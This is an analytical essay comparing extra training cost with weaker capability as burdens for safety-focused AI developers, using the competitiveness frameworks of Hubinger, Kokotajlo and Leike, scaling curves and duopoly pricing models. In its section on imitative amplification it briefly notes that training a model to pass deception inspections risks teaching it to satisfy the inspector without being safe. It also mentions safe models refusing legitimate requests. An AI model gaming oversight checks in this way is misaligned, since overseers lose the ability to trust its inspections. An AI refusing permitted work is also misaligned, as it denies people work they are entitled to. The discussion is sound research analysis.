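# Extra training cost and weaker capability: which can a safety-minded AI developer better afford?

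## Two ways a safer AI system can be at a disadvantage

A method that makes an AI system safer can put its developer at a disadvantage by making the system more expensive to train or less capable than its rivals. Some people who work on AI safety argue that the extra training cost is easier to bear, because a leading or subsidized developer pays it once, while a weaker product loses wherever it competes.

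Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If the argument holds, alignment researchers should be willing to accept much higher training costs to avoid weakening the finished model, and should be wary of methods that are cheap to apply but make the model less capable.

### Training, running and being ahead

A modern AI system such as a chatbot is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters, which are set by training. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over a very large amount of text and other data and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model further, for instance so that it follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests. The developer pays for the chips, electricity, data and researchers before it sells any answers.

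Running the finished model is a separate expense. Each time a user sends a question, the developer's computers use the trained parameters to compute an answer, and the bill grows with the number and length of the answers. Engineers call this step inference, and the money spent on it is the serving cost.

A safety method can make a model slower to train or slower to respond. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) describes a way to check, during training, which parts of an input a model relies on. In its tests on image classifiers, one pass through the training data took between 1.83 and 10.93 times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning, but the finished model had the same design and ran in the same way as before. The classifiers were small, and an ordinary pass took under a minute, so these ratios are a poor guide to the cost for a large model. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) instead slows every response, because it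 draws on a second model while the first is answering. In its default setting, responses took roughly 4.6 to 6.6 times as long, and one model with eight billion parameters went from 3.3 seconds per response to 16.9. A faster setting kept about 80% of the safety benefit and took about twice the original time.

Training overhead is the extra money, computing power or time that a safer method needs to produce a finished model. Capability shortfall is how much worse a finished model does than the best rival at the tasks users want done. How much either one hurts depends partly on the developer's lead over the next developer, measured in months or in capability.

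### Hubinger's two tests

Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, drew the distinction in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He graded each proposal on four points. Two concern safety: whether people would want a system to pursue the training objective, and whether training produces a system that does. The other two concern competition.

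Training competitiveness is about whether a team, or a group of teams, "with a reasonable lead" could use a training procedure "without completely throwing away that lead". Performance competitiveness is about whether the final product, if the proposal worked, would satisfy the uses people have for advanced AI. Hubinger's example is filling the economic niches that people want artificial general intelligence (AGI) to fill. AGI is a system with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability.

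He wants both because a safe system can still be useless. He points out that doing nothing has no chance of directly causing a catastrophe, but also leaves the world where it would have been anyway. An aligned system reduces the danger only if it has some effect, such as giving other developers an example to copy or helping with further alignment research.

Hubinger measures training competitiveness against a developer's lead, so the answer depends on which developer uses the method. A method that adds three months to training would be competitive for a developer nine months ahead of its nearest rival, but not for one two months ahead. Hubinger doesn't specify how large a "reasonable" lead is. He measures performance competitiveness against what people want AI to do, so the answer is the same whoever builds the system.

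Imitative amplification, one of his eleven proposals, could be competitive in training but not in performance, or the reverse. Developers train a model to imitate a human who can consult the model itself, and they repeat the process as the model improves. A human overseer, helped by an earlier version, periodically inspects the model for deception. The proposal would fail on training competitiveness if the models were so opaque that they hardly ever passed inspection. It would be competitive in performance only if people who split hard problems into easier pieces, and consult one another about the pieces, could solve everything users would want solved. If some problems need a flash of insight that this kind of consultation can't reproduce, the finished model will fall short however little it cost to train.

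Expense alone does not determine training competitiveness either. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, could be very costly in complicated environments. Hubinger notes that this cost would not put a developer at a disadvantage if nothing simpler could produce a powerful system, since rivals would have to pay for reinforcement learning too.

### Cost, date and performance

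In *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), written for the research project AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo calls a system performance-competitive to the extent that it does relevant tasks as well as competing systems. He calls it cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less than they do "to build and/or operate", and date-competitive to the extent that developers can create it sooner than its competitors, or not much later.

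Kokotajlo thought that which strengths matter most would depend on how AI develops. If one project's system could suddenly improve itself fast enough to give its owners a decisive advantage, the completion date would matter most. A rival design twice as capable and half the price would lose if it took 100 days longer to build. If AI spread through the economy over decades, with nobody in control of most of it, the designs with the best combination of cost and performance would win. In a long political struggle between a few powerful factions, each faction would want the most capable AI advisers it could get and would care much less about the price.

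In a comment on the copy of *three kinds of competitiveness* posted to the online forum LessWrong, Hubinger wrote that his training competitiveness "broadly maps onto" a combination of Kokotajlo's cost and date. He was then calling the other half of his scheme "objective competitiveness" and later renamed it "performance competitiveness". Kokotajlo accepted the mapping but pointed out that cost competitiveness includes the cost of operating a system, which has nothing to do with training, so the two schemes would no longer match if operating costs turned out to be large. He expected operating costs to matter much less to control of the future than the costs of creating the system.

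Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a more basic doubt in the same thread. He argued that developers can usually trade cost for performance, so he preferred a single measure, in which a system is competitive "with X% overhead". On that view a capability shortfall is a kind of cost, because a developer can spend more to make it up. Kokotajlo replied that the exchange rate varies too much for one number to be enough. Doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in a gradually changing economy, and to a hundredth in the struggle between factions. His reply is persuasive up to a point, but Christiano's argument still holds wherever more training reliably increases capability, and there the two disadvantages are harder to tell apart.

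### The alignment tax

Much of the literature groups these costs under the term "alignment tax". LessWrong defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. This cost can include developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. If the tax is zero, a developer might as well align its system. At the maximum, alignment destroys all the system's usefulness, so the developer must choose between an unaligned system and none. Christiano distinguished two responses to a tax between these extremes: persuading companies and governments to pay it, or finding methods that lower it.

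The meaning of "alignment tax" has narrowed. A forum post, *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, credits the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and its popularity to Christiano, and the reading list in the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry includes Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. Machine-learning researchers, who can measure a model's test scores more easily than a company's delays, took the term to mean lost performance. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) tested whether a prompt telling models to be helpful, honest and harmless made them worse at writing code. Small models got worse, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better.

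Later work on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, was less encouraging. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found that safety training restored the models' refusal of harmful requests but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Of the two kinds of safety data they tried, the one that made models safer also lowered accuracy more. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning score, J(θ₀) − J(θ), where J(θ₀) is the base model's score and J(θ) is its score after safety training. If the score does not drop, the tax is zero. By this definition, a method that doubled the cost of training but left the scores unchanged would have no tax.

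Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, kept the wider meaning of "alignment tax" and divided it into three kinds in his post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, published by 6 January 2023. Development taxes are the researchers' time, computing power and payments to human raters that go into aligning a model. Time-to-deployment taxes are the time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one, not counting any slowdown in pretraining. Performance taxes are losses of capability compared with an unaligned baseline.

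Leike also proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing power the aligned model needs, when it runs, to match the baseline's score. If it has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (He puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks. By the logic of his first example it should be 30%, since one of the four answers is not extra.) This converts a capability shortfall into a serving cost, which recurs with use.

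| What the safer method costs | Hubinger | Kokotajlo | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and computing power to produce the model | Training competitiveness | Cost competitiveness (building) | Development tax |
| Time to produce the model | Training competitiveness | Date competitiveness | Time-to-deployment tax |
| Money and computing power to run the model | No clear place | Cost competitiveness (operating) | Performance tax, if converted into computing power |
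| Quality of the finished model | Performance competitiveness | Performance competitiveness | Performance tax |
| Yardstick | The developer's lead (training); people's uses for AI (performance) | Competing systems | An unaligned baseline |

The bottom row matters most for what follows. A developer whose raw model is ten points better than the nearest rival's can lose four points to safety training and still sell the best model. It has incurred a performance tax in Leike's sense but has no capability shortfall. A lead can therefore make up for lost capability as well as extra training cost, so the claim that training cost is easier to bear must mean that it uses up less of the lead.

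### What the claim takes for granted

The claim is true only if the developer pays the expense once. Leike's post describes both one-time and repeated costs. Finding an alignment method that worked for systems of any capability would be a one-time cost. But if each model generation, from the start of one model's training until its successor replaces it, needs its own alignment work, the developer pays every time. A repeated cost could still be affordable. In an example about using AI systems to do alignment research, Leike supposes that the work would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before any alignment tax, so a tax of 1,000% would bring it to 11%. Records of what developers spend on training and how often they replace their models bear on whether they pay only once.

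The developer must also be able to afford the expense. Leike's guess, which he called rough, was that InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, likewise describes the cost of increasing alignment as modest relative to pretraining. Leike added that much of the effort would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. These figures come from early and fairly light methods, and a method that multiplied the whole cost of training would be harder to afford. A developer funded by investors, a parent company or a state could bear more of the expense than one that depends on sales. Company accounts and funding rounds are evidence of what a developer can afford. Laws and agreements are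 also relevant, because an expense that every rival must pay puts no one at a disadvantage.

Money cannot buy back lost time, so the claim holds only if the safer method does not cause a decisive delay. Hubinger's definition already includes time, so a rich developer can fail his test through delay alone. Leike reported that alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3 and that OpenAI could later produce a fairly good model within three, because it could reuse data and code. He warned against assuming this saving would continue, since more capable models will at some point need new techniques. How long a delay a developer can tolerate depends on how fast AI is improving and how closely its rivals follow. Researchers have tried to measure both, but the experience of developers that have paused or delayed their systems is a more direct test.

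Finally, weaker systems must lose deployment contests, in which a customer, firm or government chooses between rival finished systems. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use models through an API can easily switch suppliers. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though he cautioned that the products also differed in other ways. His argument assumes that every company starts from an equally capable pretrained model. He made an exception for AI systems that do alignment research and don't compete in a market, where he thought a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable. Data on model usage and prices can show how quickly customers leave a less capable model and whether a lower price keeps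 them.

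## The argument from one-time and recurring costs

A commenter on the forum post that Hubinger later turned into his paper argued in two sentences that extra training cost is the lighter burden. Training is a one-time cost, the commenter wrote, so a lack of training competitiveness matters less than a lack of performance competitiveness, which is a recurrent cost. The commenter gave no figures or further argument, and was replying to another reader who doubted that Hubinger's two criteria differed at all.

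The doubter had the impression that, under all eleven proposals, more spending on training would keep improving performance, however much the developer had already spent. If so, a drawback has the same effect whether it is called a higher training cost or a weaker product, because either way the developer gets less performance for the same money. The two criteria would differ only if any reasonable performance required some fixed amount of training and further training achieved little, which the doubter thought unusual.

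Another participant thought that most training setups eventually stop improving, or nearly so, and then need better algorithms or some other change. The example was AlphaZero, which learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, and whose Elo rating (a standard measure of playing strength) levelled off as training continued. The reply was that performance can keep rising across a class of similar models even though each single model levels off. GPT-3 presumably cost more to train than GPT-2, and it gave better results. Under any of Hubinger's proposals, the cost of training limits how complex a model the developer can build, and so how well the model performs.

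The comment about one-time costs met the same objection. If enough training could produce any level of performance, a model would be too weak only because its developer had stopped training too early, and the steepness of improvement would fully describe competitiveness. The participant who had cited AlphaZero replied that developers usually can't reach arbitrarily high performance by training longer, and that this was the actual reason to keep the two criteria separate.

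The thread therefore contains two defences of the same distinction, with different consequences. If weak performance is worse because it recurs, a developer should compare the extra training cost with the losses it would prevent, and might find the losses smaller. If it is worse because there is a limit to what training can achieve, no extra spending would remove the weakness, so there is nothing to compare.

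### Overhead and ceilings in numbers

Suppose an ordinary training method reaches a score S(C) with an amount C of computing power. A safer method that needs k times as much computing power for the same result reaches only S(C/k) with that amount, but with enough computing power it can match any score the ordinary method reaches. A method with a ceiling may need no more computing power than the ordinary one at first, but its score stops rising at some level A.

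How far an overhead of k lowers the score depends on how S rises with computing power. In the illustration below, each tenfold increase in computing power adds 10 points, so S(C) = 50 + 10 log₁₀ C. For any fixed budget, the safer method then scores 10 log₁₀ k points lower, which is about 3 points for a twofold overhead and 10 for a tenfold one. To close a gap of d points, the developer needs 10^(d/10) times the computing power, which is about twice as much for 3 points and a hundred times as much for 20.

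| Computing power | Ordinary method | Method with twofold overhead | Method with a ceiling of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 47 | 50 |
| 2 | 53 | 50 | 53 |
| 10 | 60 | 57 | 60 |
| 100 | 70 | 67 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 77 | 65 |

(All the scores are invented.) At small budgets, the method with the ceiling matches the ordinary method, while the other scores 3 points lower. Above a budget of about 63, the other method scores higher than the one with the ceiling. A developer that compared the two only in small experiments would choose the wrong one for a large model.

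The difference matters most to a developer with a lead. One that can spend four times as much as its nearest rival starts 6 points ahead, and adopting the method with the twofold overhead cuts that lead to 3 points. If it adopts the method with the ceiling instead, it loses its lead once the rival's score reaches 65, and its larger budget can't restore the lead unless it changes its method.

### What real training curves look like

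Research on reinforcement learning for language models separates the same two quantities. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, described a model's score during training with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before this stage of training, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. An overhead of k replaces C with C/k, which is the same as multiplying C_mid by k and leaves A unchanged. The overhead therefore moves the curve to the right, while a lower ceiling makes it level off at a lower score.

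Khatri and colleagues illustrate the curve with two training runs. One is much more efficient and makes promising early gains, but levels off lower. The other progresses more slowly and eventually overtakes it. They advise choosing designs that raise the ceiling first, then improving efficiency. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, describes the two aims as often conflated. It reports that the experiments took more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, the chips developers use for training.

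The S-curve also implies something that nobody in the forum thread mentioned. If every method flattens out at the same height, a developer with a large budget can nearly eliminate an overhead's effect on capability. For example, on a curve that rises from 0 towards 100 with B equal to 1, doubling C_mid lowers the score from 50 to 33 at a budget equal to the original C_mid, but only from 99 to 98 at a hundred times that budget. Flattening disadvantages a safer method only if that method flattens at a lower level than its rivals.

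It is less clear whether developers ever get near the flat part. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a limited budget usually stops far short of the plateau. The paper compares the S-curve with a simpler rule, like the one in the illustration above, in which multiplying computing power by a given factor always adds the same gain. Both fit the training data almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). So within the range that most developers can afford, the doubter in the forum thread has a good case that more training keeps improving performance and that overhead and shortfall are convertible.

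Because both rules fit closely, a developer can't tell from the early part of the curve which one its method will follow. According to the survey, the S-curve allows reliable extrapolation from small early runs to large ones. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* supports this only within limits. Predictions were highly reliable up to twice the computing power on mathematics and on average scores, but varied more on coding and planning tasks. In the invented table, the ceiling appears only after the budget has grown more than thirtyfold.

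Some evidence also supports the reply that classes of models keep improving even when single models plateau. The survey reports that a larger model, which divides its parameters among specialised parts, matched and then surpassed a model with eight billion parameters while using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. A developer that hits the limit of one model can often start from a bigger one. However, these experiments did not test safety methods, and a bigger model won't raise a ceiling that comes from the safety method rather than the size of the model.

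*Overtrained language models are harder to finetune* reports that longer pretraining made models forget more of their abilities when researchers fine-tuned them, and could leave the final model worse. The paper calls this "catastrophic overtraining". Many alignment methods work by fine-tuning, so a developer can't assume that a longer pretraining run will make up for any capability such a method takes away.

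### Both disadvantages in one proposal

Imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a human who can consult the model, can raise training cost or weaken capability. One source of extra training cost is the number of examples the model needs. Hubinger thought that imitating human language could probably be made efficient enough for tasks that mainly require thinking, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. If people mostly want advanced AI for thinking, that cost is bearable.

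The inspections for deception are the other source of overhead. Hubinger, discussing a different proposal, says such a check gives the developer a "mulligan", a golfing term borrowed from the researcher Chris Olah for the chance to throw away a faulty model and start again. If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, the developer will need 1/p attempts on average. That means two attempts if half of them pass, and twenty if one in twenty passes. If none ever passes, no budget is enough, and the developer has no finished model it can trust, which is worse than having a weak one.

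The proposal's target limits how capable the model can become. Repeated training pushes the model towards the behaviour of an enormous tree of humans who consult one another. Hubinger notes that the model would match the tree perfectly only if it were infinitely large and had infinite data and training time. More computing power brings the model closer to the tree, but the training doesn't reward answers better than the tree's. If the tree can't produce flashes of insight, longer training won't teach the model to produce them.

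In one variation on the proposal, the developer trains the model directly to pass the inspection instead of inspecting it from time to time. Hubinger thought that this might take much more human oversight but would make a pass more likely, so the training overhead could rise or fall. It would also risk teaching the model to satisfy the inspector without being safe. Whether the overhead rose or fell, he expected the finished system's usefulness to be effectively unchanged, because the model would still be imitating the same tree.

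Readers of the post also argued about the cost of human judgement. One compared a chess program that needed human feedback on every move with AlphaZero, which by the reader's account had beaten every other player after 72 hours of training against itself, and could not see how systems that rely on human feedback would ever compete. The reply suggested that people judge only how desirable an outcome is, while the system learns from experimental data which actions lead to it. Its writer conceded that people would find it hard to judge outcomes separately from actions. The same reply added that a "real but expensive" solution would still be better than none. That is a fair defence of methods with a high overhead, since later research can reduce that overhead, but it gives little support to a method that limits how capable a system can become.

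### Christiano's single figure

Christiano made a more careful version of the convertibility objection. He preferred a single measure, "competitive with X% overhead". He agreed that the distinction between cost and performance sometimes matters but thought there were few examples. Even nuclear weapons didn't seem to him a clear example, because people could still ask how much more it would cost to do similar damage with conventional bombs.

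He also limited the measure to small steps, because spending a thousand times more on a technology is normally impossible and nobody knows what the technology would look like at that scale. He proposed comparing each version in a series with the next, which is 10% cheaper, and counting the steps. In the illustration above, a 10% overhead lowers the score by about 0.4 points on a fixed budget, so a single figure describes the disadvantage well. A single figure works badly for a method with a ceiling. Once the ordinary method scores above 65 in the table, X has no value, because no amount of extra spending closes the gap.

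Another comment in the thread applied the figure to iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the family of methods that includes imitative amplification. Kokotajlo had thought IDA reasonably quick to develop but too expensive and not capable enough to compete. The comment described the goal as an overhead of about 10%, with performance to match. To reach it, computing the reward must take little computing power compared with the rest of training, or the developer must need the reward for only a minority of the model's attempts at a task. For example, if one attempt in ten needs a reward, and the reward takes as much computing power as the attempt itself, the overhead is 10%. The comment called whether this is possible "a big open question". According to a later comment, the best version of IDA at the time was not competitive and could not keep more powerful systems aligned.

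The exchange rates in Kokotajlo's reply imply that buyers in a gradually changing economy would accept an overhead of up to 300% for a system twice as intelligent, and that factions in a struggle for power would accept up to 9,900%. He preferred to give figures for both the extra computing power and the extra capability.

Christiano and Kokotajlo were partly discussing different exchange rates between cost and capability. Christiano's figure measures what a developer must spend to produce an equally good result. Kokotajlo's figures measure how much the people choosing a system care about quality compared with price. A developer needs both, because it can learn from training curves that gaining 3 points takes twice the computing power, but not whether anyone will switch to a rival over 3 points.

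Being able to make up for a weakness with more training doesn't refute the claim about one-time costs, because it gives the developer a choice. In the illustration, the developer can pay for twice the computing power and match its rival, or keep to the ordinary budget and compete 3 points behind for as long as the model is in use. The claim then becomes advice to pay for the extra computing power. But the doubter in the forum thread was right that nobody can sort methods into "expensive" and "weak" ones without knowing the budget.

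The advice is useless to a developer that already uses every chip it can get. It can't double its computing power, so a twofold overhead means a 3-point shortfall. The claim therefore applies to leading or subsidized developers, and even they may not be able to buy more chips immediately.

The developer could instead make up the gap after training by letting the model do more computation for each answer, as Leike's measure of lost performance assumes. In OpenAI's original chart for o1, an early reasoning model, performance rose steadily with both more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, each over roughly a hundredfold range. So the developer can fill the same gap with a one-time expense on training or a recurring expense on answers.

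Training overhead can also shorten a developer's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of about one to two years, or half to one generation of models. If the relationship is logarithmic, doubling the compute needed for training would use up roughly four to seven months of that lead. The estimate is rough and applies to whole countries, so a single training run may behave differently.

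Waiting makes a safer training method cheaper, but not necessarily relative to its rivals. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. This lets more developers reach that level, and it also raises the performance available for a given investment. A safer method that costs twice as much will therefore become affordable for any fixed task in time. But its rivals benefit from the same progress, so it will still cost twice as much as they do unless it improves faster.

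### Three futures

Which disadvantage is fatal depends on what decides the competition, and the answer differs in each of Kokotajlo's three scenarios in *three kinds of competitiveness*. He warned that he chose the scenarios as illustrations and did not think they were the most likely futures, and he called his verdicts on particular safety methods "mere hot takes".

In the scenario of sudden self-improvement that Kokotajlo called "FOOM", delay is fatal. Money is a much smaller problem, because he expected the first project able to build such a system to attract enormous investment, perhaps through nationalisation, and to spend it on the extra cost of alignment. Weaker performance doesn't matter either, as long as the system is good enough to set off the rapid improvement, which is why he thought IDA viable in this scenario. A method that couldn't reach that threshold would lose, and so would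 one that took too long, even if it cost little. For a slow method, this scenario therefore reverses the claim about one-time costs.

The claim is strongest in "Gradual Economic Takeover", a scenario in which AI spreads slowly through the economy and the most popular designs among billions of AI agents determine which values shape the future. Developers have time to get a difficult alignment method right, so delay is mostly harmless. A one-time training expense becomes small when spread over billions of copies, whereas a weaker product or higher operating costs put every copy at a disadvantage. Kokotajlo added that slow competition can be severe, since small differences in cost and performance have time to outweigh luck. He worried that some unaligned systems would gain an edge by cutting ethical corners, though he thought the gains could plausibly be small.

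In "Final Conflict", the struggle between factions, clever strategy counts for more than wealth, and a poorer faction with better judgement can overtake a richer one. Extra expense is therefore the easiest handicap to bear, but a capability shortfall is fatal because each faction depends on its AI advisers. Kokotajlo's example is impact regularization, a family of methods that discourage an AI system from having large effects on the world. An adviser to a world leader must have large effects to be useful, so the method would fail in this scenario even though it might do well in the gradual one.

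In all the scenarios, a project can survive a large training bill, at least if it can attract money, but the scenarios differ on how much being early matters. Kokotajlo hoped it would matter moderately, because he thought too little time pressure would give corner-cutting rivals time to win and too much would leave no time for alignment.

A reader of Kokotajlo's post argued that a developer can sustain a high cost of building a system more easily than a high cost of running it, and gave the example of methods that need human approval long after the system is in use. Kokotajlo, by contrast, expects operating costs to matter less to control of the future than the costs of creating a system.

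The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Kokotajlo was asking who ends up in control. If the decisive moment comes soon after a system exists, its operating costs have little time to add up. One forum writer wrote that GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train and pennies to run. But at one cent per answer, half a billion answers would cost as much as a five-million-dollar training run. In another forum discussion, a participant guessed that running AI systems would continue to cost more than training them across the whole economy. Operating costs matter most in Kokotajlo's own gradual scenario, where billions of agents are at work, and his expectation about those costs is hard to defend there.

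### Where the argument needs evidence

If a safer method adds $100 million to the cost of training, and a weaker model would lose its developer $1 million a day, the safer method costs less for any model that stays in use for more than 100 days. This conclusion depends entirely on the figures. If the developer has to pay the extra training cost again for every model generation, each generation must stay in use long enough to recover it.

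By definition, no budget can lift a method above its ceiling. Researchers can learn whether a particular safety method has a ceiling, and whether rivals will ever exceed it, only by building and testing systems. Training curves from reinforcement learning give some reason to think that many ceilings lie beyond what developers can currently afford to reach. They give no assurance that this is true of methods like imitative amplification, where the limit comes from what the model learns to copy.

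The argument most needs evidence that a recurring cost is worse than a one-time cost. A weaker model is weaker every time someone uses it, but this costs the developer money only when it changes someone's choice. A company that uses a model to sort invoices may never notice a 3-point gap, while one that uses it to find flaws in software may change supplier within a week. If most customers resemble the first company, a shortfall could recur millions of times and still cost less than one expensive training run.

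## Economic models of extra training cost and weaker products

Leike measures lost performance by how much more computing power a model needs for each answer to make up for its weakness. A developer that uses more computing power in this way can compare the two disadvantages in dollars, as a larger training bill and a larger serving bill.

### Break-even for one model

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes a model that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and so costs 30% more to serve. Suppose a developer can choose between two safety methods. The first adds 50% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and leaves the model at full strength. The second adds nothing to the training cost, but the model then needs 30% more computing power, as in the paper's example, to match the full-strength one. The first method costs an extra $0.5 billion, once. The second costs an extra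 30% of what the developer would have spent on serving the full-strength model. The second is therefore cheaper if serving the full-strength model would cost less than $0.5 billion ÷ 0.3, or about $1.67 billion, over its life.

In general, the break-even serving bill is the extra training cost divided by the fractional increase in serving cost. For a $1 billion training run:

| Training overhead | 10% extra serving cost | 30% extra serving cost | 100% extra serving cost |
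|---|---|---|---|
| 50% ($0.5 billion) | $5 billion | $1.67 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 200% ($2 billion) | $20 billion | $6.67 billion | $2 billion |
| 900% ($9 billion) | $90 billion | $30 billion | $9 billion |

A developer that sells its model for a year reaches $1.67 billion in serving costs if it spends about $139 million a month. If a successor replaces the model after six months, the developer would have to spend $278 million a month to reach the same total, and the successor may also need the expensive training method.

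The developer has to commit to the extra training cost before it knows how popular the model will be. If the serving bill comes to only $0.2 billion, the weaker model would have cost an extra $0.06 billion, while the expensive training run still costs an extra $0.5 billion. If the serving bill reaches $10 billion, the weaker model costs an extra $3 billion. Extra training cost therefore suits a developer that can count on heavy use, which usually means one of the leaders. The developer also has to pay for training before serving. If its investors expect a return of 20% a year and the training bill comes a year before the typical serving bill, the extra training in effect costs $0.6 billion, and the break-even serving bill rises to $2 billion.

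All of this assumes that extra attempts can make up for weaker capability. Suppose a rival's model solves 75% of a set of hard tasks at the first attempt and the safer model solves 50%. If the attempts are independent and the developer can tell which answer is right, two attempts by the safer model succeed 75% of the time, at an extra cost of 100% on those tasks. A model that solved only 20% at each attempt would need seven attempts, an extra cost of 600%. More attempts would not help a model that could never solve the tasks.

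Alignment work can also reduce serving costs. Leike reports that people, on average, significantly preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples. He thought most customers would probably prefer InstructGPT to an untuned model of similar size, even if the untuned model used much more computing power per answer. He cautioned that such comparisons leave out content restrictions, which can make a safe model refuse legitimate requests.

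### When a weaker product loses its customers

The break-even calculation also assumes that no customer leaves, although Leike feared that even a small performance tax might drive many away. Economists have a standard model of competition between two firms that sell products of different quality.

In the lecture slides *Product differentiation*, Nilssen separates products that differ in colour or location, where customers disagree about which is best, from products that differ in quality, where they all agree. In his model of quality competition, each customer buys one unit or nothing. A customer with taste θ who pays a price p for a product of quality s gains θs − p, so θ is what that customer would pay for one more unit of quality. Tastes are spread evenly from a to b. The weaker firm's product has quality s₁ and the stronger firm's has s₂. Each unit costs either firm c to supply. The firms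 set prices at the same time, and neither can increase its profit by changing its price alone.

The resulting prices are:

p₁ = c + (b − 2a)(s₂ − s₁)/3

p₂ = c + (2b − a)(s₂ − s₁)/3

Customers whose taste for quality is above (a + b)/3 buy the better product, and the rest buy the weaker one. The weaker firm's share of customers is therefore (b − 2a)/(3(b − a)). If the keenest customer values quality four times as much as the least keen, with a = 1 and b = 4, the weaker firm gets 2/9 of the market.

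| Taste of the keenest customer, relative to the least keen | Weaker firm's share of customers | Weaker firm's share of combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times or less | 0 | 0 |
| 3 times | 17% | 4% |
| 4 times | 22% | 8% |
| 10 times | 30% | 15% |
| Approaching infinity | Approaches 33% | Approaches 20% |

The weaker firm loses every customer when b is at most 2a. Suppose it has already cut its price to cost, and the stronger firm charges a premium of m for each unit of extra quality. Only customers with a taste of at least m will pay the premium, so the stronger firm's profit is proportional to m(b − m), which is greatest when m = b/2. If b/2 is no more than a, even the least keen customer will pay that premium, and the weaker firm sells nothing. When customers' tastes vary more widely, the stronger firm earns more by charging a high price and leaving the least keen customers to its rival.

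The size of the quality gap doesn't affect the weaker firm's market share, because the discount on its product grows in proportion to the gap, so the same customers choose it. But both firms' profits rise in proportion to the gap, because firms with similar products compete their prices down towards cost. When a = 1 and b = 4, the stronger firm earns 49 units of profit for each point of the gap, and the weaker firm earns 4.

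In one example, a developer earns 294 units when its model is 6 points ahead of its nearest rival's. If a safety method takes 3 points off the finished model, the developer still has the best product and the same customers, but it earns 147. If the method takes off 9 points, the developer falls 3 points behind and earns 12. A loss of capability can therefore be expensive even when the developer stays in first place.

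This pattern holds only within limits. Every customer must find something worth buying. With a = 1, b = 4 and no running costs, that requires the stronger product to have at most 2.5 times the quality of the weaker one. The firms must also have equal running costs, which is exactly what Leike's conversion changes. With separate costs c₁ and c₂, the same equations give the weaker firm a share of

[(b − 2a) + (c₂ − c₁)/(s₂ − s₁)] / (3(b − a)).

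A weaker product that is cheaper to run can therefore keep some customers even when they all have similar tastes. If b = 2a, its share is zero when both products cost the same to run and positive as soon as it costs less. But a developer that spends more on each answer to make up for its weakness matches the rival's product at a higher cost. If the rival spends $1 on a given amount of work and the developer spends $1.30, the rival can charge $1.29 and take every customer. If customers vary enough, the developer would do better to sell the weaker product at a discount.

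Extra training cost doesn't affect either firm's price, because the money is already spent when the firms compete. This supports the claim that a one-time expense is easier to bear, but only for some developers. If expensive training only makes a developer's product as good as its rival's, both firms charge just what it costs to serve customers, and neither earns back what it spent on training. The developer needs a better product than its rival's, or a funder who doesn't need the money back.

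The model leaves out much that matters to buyers of AI systems. It assumes that customers can judge quality before they buy, pay nothing to switch and never use two products at once. It also assumes that they agree on which product is better, whereas some buyers might prefer a cautious system and others a permissive one. A developer whose product suits a particular group can keep that group without matching its rival on quality. Products in a market often differ both in quality and in which buyers they suit, and Schmutzler (2024) proposes a framework for analysing these differences together.

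### Why few developers may survive

Nilssen's example has only two firms, but the theory also implies a limit on how many can survive. Shaked and Sutton's *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982) models firms that decide whether to enter a market, then choose the quality of their products, then set prices. Customers in this model differ in income instead of taste. A customer with income t who buys quality u at price p gets a satisfaction of u × (t − p), so richer customers will pay more for quality. Production costs nothing. If the richest customer has between two and four times the income of the poorest, exactly two products have customers.

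The limit arises because the customer equally willing to buy the best or second-best product has less than half the richest customer's income. The customer equally willing to buy the second-best or third-best has less than half of that, or under a quarter of the richest customer's income. If nobody in the market is that poor, the third-best product has no buyers. Competition between the top two has pushed their prices so low that even the poorest customer would rather buy one of them than get the third for free.

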